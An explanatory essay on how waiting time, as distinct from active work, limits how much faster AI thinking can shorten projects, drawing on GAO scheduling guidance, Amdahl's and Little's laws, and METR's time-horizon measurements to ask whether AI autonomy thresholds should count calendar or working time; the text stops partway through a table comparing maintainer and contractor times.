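# Waiting Time in Projects That Faster Thinking Cannot Shorten, and Whether AI Autonomy Thresholds Should Count It

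## Working time, waiting time and calendar time

A project that takes people three months usually involves a good deal less than three months of work, because people sleep, take weekends off, and wait for computers, laboratories, reviewers and customers. This difference matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence, because an AI system that thinks and writes ten times faster than a person can shorten the work but has little effect on how quickly cells divide, permit offices decide or customers reply. It also matters for safety policy. Some proposals describe a dangerous level of AI ability by the length of a human project that an AI could carry out alone, and a length in months can mean either months of work or months on the calendar.

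*Elapsed time*, also called calendar time or wall-clock time, is all the time between a project's start and finish. *Active work* is the hours in which a person or an AI is thinking, writing, coding or handling something for the project. *Waiting time* is the hours in which the project cannot advance until something outside the worker finishes or answers. *Off-hours* are the nights, weekends and breaks when people are not working and nothing outside holds the project up. A night during which a computer runs a long calculation counts as waiting time, because the project could not have advanced even if someone had been working. The *waiting share* is waiting time divided by elapsed time.

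Project planners have long made similar distinctions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, separates an activity's duration from the effort it takes. GAO's *Best Practice 4* gives the example of two painters who each work two eight-hour days, for a duration of two days and an effort of 32 hours. An activity that starts on a Thursday and ends the following Tuesday lasts four working days and spans six calendar days. GAO also estimates that roughly 60 to 80 percent of an eight-hour day is productive, with meetings, calls and e-mail taking the rest, so hours at the office overstate active work.

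Using the wrong calendar can move a finish date by weeks. In GAO's *Calendars*, a 60-day activity takes about two months if people work every day and about three if they work five days a week. Professionals make this mistake. GAO found that the pilot schedule for a federal identity card for transport workers had 259 of 302 activities on a seven-day calendar with no holidays. An earlier version had several sites finishing their data submissions on Christmas Day.

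Manufacturers divide time more simply. *The Lean Enterprise*, a handbook on cutting waste from production, defines lead time as process time plus waiting time, without counting nights and weekends separately. This matters little when comparing two human teams with similar hours, but it hides a large difference when one of the workers never needs to stop.

### Where the waiting comes from

Waiting has four main sources: machine runs, queues, approvals and outside feedback. An engineer who starts training a model cannot choose the next design until the run ends. A team ready to test its equipment may have to wait because an unrelated project has the test facility that week. A builder may need a permit before digging. A company that sends a trial version to customers learns nothing until they have used it. Many projects go through the same wait repeatedly, in *feedback rounds* in which the team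 acts, waits for a result and decides what to do next.

The length of a *physical wait* depends on a process in the world, such as cell growth or a training run on given hardware, while the length of an *institutional wait* depends on a rule, a queue or another person's schedule. The standard example of a physical wait is fresh concrete. GAO's *Lags and Leads* uses it to explain a "lag", which is time that passes between two activities with no effort or resources attached. Builders cannot remove the forms from basement walls until the concrete cures. Other work on the house can continue during that time, so curing delays the finish only if it lies on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

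Scheduling software can make different kinds of waiting look alike. *Lag and float*, a section of a planners' handbook for Oracle Primavera P6 Version 8, treats both the drying of concrete and a five-day gap between submitting a permit and starting to dig as lags. GAO's *Using Lags* advises against using a lag for procurement or other work by outside parties, because a lag is a fixed number that does not change with the availability of resources. This advice is about how to record waits, but the two waits also differ in whether extra staff could shorten them. More clerks at the permit office could shorten the five days, but more workers on the building site would not make the concrete dry faster.

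Real delays often combine working time and waiting time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes its own routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff run an AI model six times on every task in a test suite, about a thousand runs, which in theory should take about a day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people check suspicious results by hand. The day of running is mostly a physical wait. The rest is some mix of repairs, checking, nights and waiting for colleagues. METR gives no breakdown, so we can't tell from the total alone how much time a faster worker would save.

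People who write about AI sometimes call physical waits irreducible. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, imagines very capable AI systems that work at 10 to 100 times human speed but are still held up by the "speed of the outside world". He writes that experiments on cells and animals take a certain time that "may be irreducible", and that scientists often need to run many of them in sequence, each building on the last. A large project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no added intelligence can reduce. Amodei lists constraints from humans separately, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's willingness to change their habits.

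The same essay then argues that most of these limits, though hard in the short run, may give way later, and that only physical laws are absolute. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or governments might create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that, for most of the bottlenecks, anyone can be confident they can't be sped up or bypassed. Both seem right about the logic, and they differ mainly on how soon and how far the limits would yield. The time concrete takes to cure depends on the mix and the temperature. A training run takes twenty days on a given set of chips with a given algorithm, and an approval takes fifteen days under the present rules. Anyone who calls a wait irreducible therefore has to state which method, hardware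 and rules they are assuming.

### An invented twelve-week project

In an invented example, one engineer builds a program that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need, and the project takes twelve weeks, or 2,016 hours, from start to finish.

| Part of the project | Hours | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Active work | 167 | The engineer's speed |
| Off-hours | 553 | Sleep, evenings, weekends |
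| Training runs | 480 | Physical: the algorithm and the hardware |
| Queue for a shared computer | 120 | Institutional: other users |
| Privacy approval | 360 | Institutional: the hospital's rules and staff |
| Trial on the wards | 336 | Institutional: when nurses can use it and report |
| Total | 2,016 | |

The work and the off-hours, meaning evenings and weekends, total 720 hours, or 30 days, which is an ordinary month in a job. The waits come one after another and add 1,296 hours, or 54 days. Waiting therefore takes up 64 percent of the calendar time, and active work about one-twelfth.

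A real engineer would work on other projects during the waits, so a manager can remember a three-month project while the timesheet shows a month's work. Anyone who converted "three months" to hours at the usual full-time rate would get about 500 hours, three times the true figure. Unlike most real projects, the example also allows no tasks to overlap. If the engineer could write the user manual during a training run, those hours would count as active work and the project would finish sooner.

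The off-hours have a separate line because an AI can remove them without thinking any faster. A system that worked around the clock at the engineer's pace would finish in 1,463 hours, a little under nine weeks. Factories get the same gain from night shifts. GAO mentions test facilities that operate 24 hours a day while some of the staff work four ten-hour days a week. If a test there ends at two in the morning and nobody starts the next one until eight, the six hours between are off-hours, but a worker who never sleeps could start the next test at two. Faster thinking can directly shorten only the 167 hours of work.

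Other people's off-hours are harder to remove. The fifteen days for privacy approval include the privacy office's nights and weekends, and perhaps only a few hours of anyone reading the file. For the engineer, all fifteen days are waiting time, and working differently would not shorten them. The wait would shrink if the office worked through the night or had an AI read the file, but whether it may do so depends on the hospital's rules.

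### What "one month" means for an AI

METR compares AI systems with people using the *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve in which the chance of success is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the time the task takes people, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

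Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, defines an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. The name leads many readers to think it means the time an AI can run unattended, but the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Kwa also points out that every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration, where much institutional waiting arises.

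An *autonomy threshold* is a level of independent AI capability at which a developer or evaluator says the risk requires new safeguards. It is one kind of capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the published safety policies of twelve companies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The abilities most relevant to autonomy are automating AI research and, in some policies, autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running.

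One month has become a common marker for long-horizon AI. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed grading AI by how long human experts get for a task. A "1-month AGI" would beat most experts who have a month, on most cognitive tasks. Ngo's examples include founding a startup, supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. People doing any of these spend much of the month waiting for somebody or something, and Ngo does not specify whether he means a month of work or a calendar month. For their own forecast, Kwa and colleagues counted a month as about 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, rather than the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month, because humans cannot work 24/7.

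The two readings of "one month" describe different projects. A project with 167 hours of active work might take one calendar month or, like the hospital program, nearly three. A project that takes one calendar month, or 730 hours, would contain only about 60 hours of work if it had the hospital program's proportions. A "one month" threshold would therefore apply to an AI with a 60-hour time horizon if it counts calendar time, and to one with a 167-hour horizon if it counts only working time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, going from 60 hours to 167 would take about ten months, and less if progress is faster. The hospital program's proportions are invented, so the ten months only illustrate the scale of the effect.

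For short tasks, the choice hardly matters. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a checkpoint of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and a person can do most such tasks within a working day with little waiting. Measurement has also stayed close to tasks of this length. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then had.

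The length of a longer task is also ambiguous because it depends on how many people are working. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that months-long work can be split among several people working in parallel. A colleague of Cotra's had proposed measuring a task's intrinsic difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. The two measures had been very similar in METR's suite, where tasks ran up to perhaps 20 hours, but Cotra expects them to diverge rapidly beyond that. In GAO's painting example, a second painter halves the days but leaves the 32 hours of effort unchanged. Extra people do not make concrete cure faster, so a large team's calendar time would increasingly consist of waiting.

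Proposed thresholds are now long enough for the difference between working time and calendar time to matter. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 forum post, suggests halting AI development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. METR counts two months as about 334 hours of work, while two calendar months are 1,460 hours. The post bases the two months on how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. It does not specify how much of that time the researcher spends waiting for experiments to finish.

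## How much faster thinking shortens a project that has to wait

The waiting share of a project limits how much sooner a faster worker can finish it. Suppose a project takes *T* hours, with a share *w* of them waiting and the rest work. A worker who is *k* times faster needs (1 − *w*)*T*/*k* hours for the work and still waits *wT* hours. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

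As *k* grows, the time spent working approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*w*. If half the project is waiting, a worker ten times faster makes it 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast worker would make it only twice as fast. If 10 percent is waiting, the first worker would make it 5.3 times as fast and the second 10 times.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), a designer at IBM, argued that many processors working together could not replace one fast one. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were data housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, so extra processors could raise the speed at most five to seven times. The paper had no equations, and the formula came later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to teams of AI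 agents, where the part that does not shrink is the novel work that a human still has to think through.

### A worker who never stops

The formula counts all time that is not waiting as work, including nights and weekends. This is about right for a person who works ten times faster but keeps office hours, because a tenth as many working days include a tenth as many nights. The twelve-week hospital program, 64 percent of which is waiting, would take that person 1,368 hours. An AI that works around the clock would need only the 1,296 hours of waiting plus 167/*k* hours of work.

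| Who does the work | Elapsed hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, with nights and weekends off | 2,016 | 1.00 |
| Human speed, round the clock | 1,463 | 1.38 |
| Ten times faster, round the clock | 1,313 | 1.54 |
| Infinitely fast | 1,296 | 1.56 |
| Ten times faster, round the clock, with training runs and computer queue halved | 1,013 | 1.99 |

Most of the AI's advantage in this project comes from working through nights and weekends, which saves 553 hours. Thinking ten times faster saves another 150 hours. Going from ten times faster to infinitely fast saves only 17 more, whereas halving the training runs and the queue saves 300.

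How much time faster thinking can save also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is someone who already works around the clock at human speed, waiting takes up 89 percent of the project, and faster thinking could shorten the project by at most 11 percent.

### Waits that overlap

The hospital program's waits simply add up. In most projects some waits overlap with work or with each other, and only the critical path sets the finish date. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described a way to find that path, which they had developed at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand. The planner draws each job as an arrow from one event to another. An event can happen only when every job leading into it has finished, so its earliest time is

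*t<sub>j</sub>* = max(*t<sub>i</sub>* + *y<sub>ij</sub>*),

where *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the duration of the job from event *i* to event *j*, and the maximum covers all the jobs that end at *j*. The earliest time of the last event is the shortest possible length of the project. A job is critical if delaying it delays the finish. Any other job has *float*, which is the time it can slip without doing so.

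Kelley and Walker counted deliveries and the authorisation of funds as jobs, so their calculation included waits as well as work. In a trial on paper, they planned a $10 million chemical plant and found that about 10 percent of the jobs and seven of the 156 deliveries were critical. DuPont's usual schedulers had not identified three of those seven as critical. A DuPont works in Louisville used the method on actual maintenance shutdowns and cut their average length from 125 hours to 93. Most of the gain came from better analysis of the schedule, before any attempt to make people work faster.

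Amdahl's formula also tends to overstate how much faster workers could shorten a project when the waiting share is measured at human speed, because slow work can hide a delay. Suppose an engineer spends 200 hours writing software. Meanwhile a colleague designs a part in 20 hours and orders it, and it takes 120 hours to arrive. The part arrives after 140 hours, before anyone needs it, so the waiting share is zero. According to the formula, workers ten times faster would finish the project in 20 hours. But the design would take two hours and the delivery would still take 120, so the project would take 122 hours, a speed-up of only 1.6. The delivery did not affect the original schedule, but it would determine most of the shorter one. Kelley and Walker told their conference audience that compressing a schedule adds critical paths.

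Planners can also make waits overlap on purpose. If the hospital's privacy office let the engineer train the program on artificial data while it reviewed the file, the 360 hours of approval could run alongside the 600 hours of training and queueing. At ten times human speed, the project would then take 953 hours, which saves more time than halving the runs and the queue would. Faster approval would not shorten the project further, because approval would no longer be on the critical path.

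### Many projects, one queue

A worker can fill the waits in one project with work on others. At ten times human speed, the hospital program takes 1,313 hours, of which about 17 are work. One AI could in principle keep 78 such projects going at once, though each would still take nearly eight weeks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this to Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl in which extra capacity is used to do more in the same time rather than to finish the same work sooner. A company that wants 78 hospital programs would gain a lot from this, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next.

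Seventy-eight projects would also send 78 files to the privacy office. Little's law relates the number of files there to the time each one waits:

*L* = *λW*,

where *L* is the average number of items in a system, *λ* the average number arriving per day, and *W* the average number of days each one stays. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof for a period that starts and ends with the system empty. Add up all the time that all the items spend inside. Dividing this total by the length of the period gives the average number present, and dividing it by the number of items gives the average wait. Both averages come from the same total, because an item standing in a queue adds to the count and to the waiting at once. The ratio between them is the number of arrivals divided by the length of the period, which is *λ*.

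If the privacy office receives and finishes two files a day and has 30 open, a file takes 15 days on average. If faster engineers raise the number of open files to 60 and the office still finishes two a day, the average will settle at 30 days. Little's law holds whatever order the office takes the files in. Little stresses that it is a rule for measurement, so it does not predict how many files will be open next month.

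Kingman's approximation, which the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, gives such a prediction for a queue with one server:

average wait ≈ *u*/(1 − *u*) × (*c<sub>a</sub>*² + *c<sub>s</sub>*²)/2 × *s*.

Here *u* is utilisation, the share of time the server is busy, and *s* is the average time a job takes once it starts. The terms *c<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>s</sub>* measure how irregular the arrivals and the job lengths are, each as a standard deviation divided by the mean. The first factor, *u*/(1 − *u*), is the main cause of long waits. It is 4 at 80 percent utilisation and 19 at 95 percent, so less than a fifth more work makes the wait almost five times as long.

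Faster workers can lengthen a queue in this way by sending more jobs to a computer or a reviewer whose capacity has not changed. If the users of the hospital's shared computer took on enough extra projects to raise its utilisation from 80 to 95 percent, the time in the queue would rise from 120 hours to 570. The project would then take 1,763 hours at ten times human speed, 300 more than a round-the-clock worker at human speed needed with the shorter queue. At 100 percent utilisation the formula has no finite answer, and the queue grows until people submit fewer jobs or somebody adds capacity.

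Many organisations already run close to that point. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) reports that managers surveyed on executive courses kept their product developers more than 98 percent busy on average. It also describes a drug company whose scientists waited three to four months for animal tests that took little more than a week. The company judged its testing department on how fully it used its resources, so the department had no slack. The tests were a physical wait, but most of the delay was institutional, and spare capacity or fewer active projects could have cut it.

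AI-written drafts can also make tasks wait longer for the people who check them, even when they reduce the average work per task. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that can either do a task by hand in an hour on average or spend half an hour checking an AI draft. In their example, 15 percent of the drafts contain an error that slips through and later needs a long repair. The AI route averages 0.85 hours of human time per task, but that time varies far more than it does by hand. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes before anyone starts on an AI-drafted task, compared with 33 minutes by hand, though the shorter handling time almost exactly offsets the longer wait. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the team is so busy that the lower average matters more than the variation, and the AI route has the shorter queue.

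These numbers are illustrative, but the model shows more generally that an overloaded team gets relief only if checking and repairs together take less human time than doing the task by hand, however fast the AI produces its draft. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that reviewers in a congested queue have good reason to check fewer drafts, since every minute of checking delays all the other tasks. A team might therefore keep its queue short by letting more errors through.

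### Replacing waiting with thought

Amdahl's formula assumes the waits are fixed, but a better thinker may not need all of them. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online material for a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accepts that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. It argues that extra thought can often let them run fewer, faster or more informative tests, so the need for experiments limits them much less than it seems to.

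Economists have a formula for how well one input can stand in for another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research, with computing power *K* and thinking labour *L*:

pace of progress = [*αK<sup>ρ</sup>* + (1 − *α*)*L<sup>ρ</sup>*]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

*ρ* determines how easily the two inputs can replace each other. If *K* stays at 1 and *ρ* is negative, the pace can never exceed *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, however much thinking anyone adds. When *ρ* is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *α* in place of the waiting share. Forethought sets *α* at one half, so the ceiling is 2 when *ρ* is −1, about 6 when it is −0.4 and about 30 when it is −0.2, and there is no ceiling when *ρ* is zero.

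Economic estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought's best guess for AI research is between −0.2 and 0, partly because AI researchers can redesign their experiments in ways that have no counterpart in a factory. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured *ρ* well for AI research. Forethought points out that the economic estimates are a poor guide too. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and the forecasts apply them to changes of a thousandfold or more. Computing power is also not quite the same as waiting, because a laboratory with more chips can often shorten a run instead of doing more runs.

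To finish in a tenth of the time, the hospital program would have to take about 202 hours. The work would use 17 of those, so the waits would have to shrink sevenfold, from 1,296 hours to 185. How far thinking can replace waiting depends on what each wait is for. Eliminating the training runs and the queue would still leave 713 hours, because the privacy approval and the trial on the wards would remain.

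Sometimes the answer is already in old data. Einstein's general theory of relativity correctly gave Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before and which Newton's theory got slightly wrong. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that careful thinkers therefore didn't need to wait for the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how the Sun bends starlight. It puts that wait at eight years, but the eclipse came less than four years after Einstein finished the theory in 1915. Old data can settle a question when it already distinguishes between the rival answers. The hospital's records can't show how nurses will react to a forecast they have never seen, so the ward trial is still necessary.

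Better-chosen experiments reduce the number of feedback rounds. Suppose one of 16 settings is making a program fail, and each test takes a night. Checking the settings one at a time could take 15 nights. Testing half of the remaining settings each night takes four. With 15 machines, one night is enough, but that requires 15 tests instead of four. The halving method can go wrong if the fault appears only when two settings combine, and tests can't run in parallel if each depends on the result of the last. If the machines are shared, parallel tests also have to wait in the queue.

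When tests are expensive, people already think more so that they can run fewer of them. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs little, while designers of space probes think for much longer and pack many experiments into one launch. A fast AI could plan every slow experiment the way those designers plan a launch, because the extra thinking would take it little time.

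Early stopping shortens the rounds themselves. If the hospital program's 480 hours of training consist of ten 48-hour runs, and the engineer can recognise eight of them as hopeless and stop them after 12 hours, training takes 192 hours. The method fails when early results are misleading, for example when a design that learns slowly at first would have overtaken the others by the end. The gain from AI is less than the 288 hours saved in this example, because human researchers already stop runs that are clearly failing.

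Smaller tests could save even more time in AI research, where a laboratory can try an idea on a small model before spending weeks on a large one, but it is an open question whether the results carry over. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. If an idea helps a small model but not a large one, the laboratory finds out only after the long run, and the small test has added to the delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model, and a benchmark of AI research engineering does not capture this bottleneck.

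Forethought responds to this worry with historical evidence. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers can now run fewer experiments at close to full size. If progress in algorithms depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is decent evidence that the results of small experiments carry over to larger scales to some extent. However, the number of AI researchers also grew rapidly in those years, which could have hidden a slowdown.

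Even if small tests were perfect, developers would still have to wait for the final training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. It is unclear how much either can help, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such slow processes hold back progress.

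Simulation replaces a real-world test with a calculation. AI systems have learned to control robots in simulation, sometimes without training on a real one. This works when the simulator includes the factors that determine the outcome, which usually requires people to understand the process well already. A simulated hospital ward would reproduce its programmer's assumptions about nurses, which the trial is meant to check. An accurate simulation can also take so long to run that the project still has to wait.

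A faster instrument shortens every later round, but if it takes *B* hours to build and saves *d* hours a round, the project recovers the building time only after *B*/*d* rounds. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the hypothetical example of ordering a single bacterium whose genes produce every drug a researcher wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. Developing such a bacterium would take many rounds of slow laboratory work.

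Its historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The faster instruments greatly increased the pace, but the project was only 13 percent shorter than planned because most of its time had passed before the instruments were ready.

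## What the clock includes when people are timed on benchmark tasks

Estimating how much time faster thinking could save on a project requires knowing how many of its hours are active work. For software and AI research, forecasters often base their hours on METR's time horizons, which are derived from how long skilled people take to do benchmark tasks. Those timings leave out almost all institutional waits, but it is less clear whether they leave out physical waits, such as the time a training run takes to finish.

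### From a contractor's attempt to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering. The other 66 tasks were single steps that take people 30 seconds or less, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

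For the longer tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. METR records their screens and audio to check for cheating. On HCAST, contractors earn a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other people.

METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, found by multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one contractor needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because a few people take much longer than the rest and because it predicts AI performance better. According to METR, ordinary averages would make the times about 25 percent longer, as in this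 example.

Discarding failures makes tasks look shorter, because people who would have needed a long time often give up. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend discarding the failures by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

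METR runs each AI agent several times on every task, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits the logistic curve described earlier. With natural logarithms and a slope β of 1, an AI with a two-hour 50% horizon has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour one. The real slopes are a little gentler, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

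The curve averages over tasks that differ a great deal. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR limits how long an AI's run may last, but it does not use the AI's running time to calculate the time horizon. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the AI waited for its programs to finish, and any waiting it includes was done by the people who were timed on the tasks.

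### Breaks and running code

Kwa and colleagues do not specify whether the clock stopped when contractors took breaks, or whether it kept running while their code ran. They give exact timing rules only for the single-step tasks, where the timer started after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose an answer.

For longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors also spent over 25 percent of their time reminding themselves of things they half knew, such as how to forward a network port. The researchers give no figure for time spent watching a program run.

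In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, a platform from the UK government's AI Security Institute that makes it easy to leave breaks out of task times. *Human Agent*, the institute's guide to timing people on Inspect, lists commands for stopping the task clock when a person pauses and for restarting it. It describes no automatic stop for long-running programs, so whether machine time counts depends on the instructions people get and on when they stop the clock. The timings in the 2025 paper came from METR's older platform, Vivaria, so Inspect's commands don't show how those contractors took their breaks.

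Machine time can be a large part of such work. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI research agents improving other AI systems spent between 35 and 95 percent of elapsed time waiting for training runs, submitting results and having them graded. The share would be lower for people doing the same work, because they take longer to do everything else.

Suppose a task needs one hour of work and a seven-hour training run. If the clock includes the run, METR would rate the task at eight hours. But an AI that can do the hour of work can probably also wait for the run, so tasks like this would raise its measured time horizon without showing that it can do eight hours of work.

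One experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that a task can take people longer without becoming harder for an AI. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34 percent to 50. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", but the document used the name "ARA report", so the model often searched for the exact name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

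If machine time made up the same share of every task, counting it would not change forecasts much. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would delay the date of a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years. Forecasts are far more sensitive to how fast horizons grow. If machine time makes up a larger share of long tasks than of short ones, counting it would make horizons appear to grow faster than the ability to do the work.

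### Eight hours for a research problem

On RE-Bench, contractors had eight hours to get the highest score they could, so METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours. An AI succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

Most of these problems involve running experiments. In one, the contractor must make a training script faster without changing what it does. In another, the contractor must predict the best size and training length for a language model, using only test runs that take less than a fiftieth of the computation the model itself would need.

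If the eight hours are ordinary clock time, as the description suggests, they include both thinking and waiting for experiments to run. If each feedback round takes half an hour of thought and a half-hour run, a contractor can complete eight rounds. Someone who thinks ten times faster could complete 14, and nobody could complete more than 16. Because the time limit is fixed, waiting lowers the score instead of delaying the finish. Contractors can recover some of the time by planning the next experiment while the current one runs.

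The runs also have to be short. Each test run in the prediction problem must use fewer than 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations. The Nvidia H100 chips METR used for these tasks can each perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a run could take as little as ten seconds, or perhaps a few minutes if it used the chip inefficiently. Doing well on RE-Bench is therefore little evidence that a person can manage the months-long final training run of a leading model.

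AI agents from 2024 rarely matched the human average within this format. In Kwa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o never did, o1 did in 7 percent of runs, and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 11 percent. In 2025, o3 reached 40 percent. That was close to human performance, because a person would match the human average only about half the time. The contractors could use AI tools on RE-Bench, which may have raised the human average.

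The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, low-budget tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew. METR has since measured the budget in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the effort behind each record, it estimated that a one percent speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 percent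 faster.

Unlike a time limit, a budget in money counts waiting only if the waiting costs something. Labour, chips and AI use all cost money, but a night between two experiments is free if nobody is paid for it and no chips are running. The expenditure horizon can therefore show which worker is cheaper without showing which would finish first.

### What the tasks leave out

No task in the 2025 suite requires contractors to cooperate or compete with anyone, so they never need an approval, a customer's reply or a colleague's review. The environments are mostly static, so little changes unless the contractor acts. A program scores every result, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt.

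The timings also leave out long physical waits. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, so it could not have timed them on a task that included a three-day cell culture or a week of customer trials. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals can change along the way.

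To measure the effect of such complications, Kwa and colleagues checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that make real work "messy", including a changing environment, coordination in real time and unclear scoring. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate of AI agents by about eight percentage points.

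AI agents improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that the trend carries over to less tidy work. The result can't show how agents handle a project that stops for a week to wait for someone else's decision, because the suite contains no such project.

Static environments also hide the disadvantage of thinking slowly. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compared a reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, with a faster decision model called Jev on six types of computer game. When the games paused while the models thought, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol's average score was 1.51 and Jev's was 13.51. In METR's tasks, an agent can usually think for as long as its limits allow without missing anything.

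Many tests of agents that operate ordinary computer programs have the same limitation. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) explains that the testing software often captures the screen, waits for the agent to choose an action, carries it out, and only then looks at the screen again. *cua-speedrun* (2026) at least separates the agent's time from the environment's time by adding up how long the computer takes to carry out each action and return the new screen. Similar timing records for METR's contractors would show how much of each task's length was spent waiting for machines.

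### The cost of not knowing the code

A missing break or a slow program may matter less than whether the person already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues took five recent problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the maintainers' times with those of outside contractors. One problem turned out to be two separate jobs, and contractors attempted four of the jobs.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
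|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
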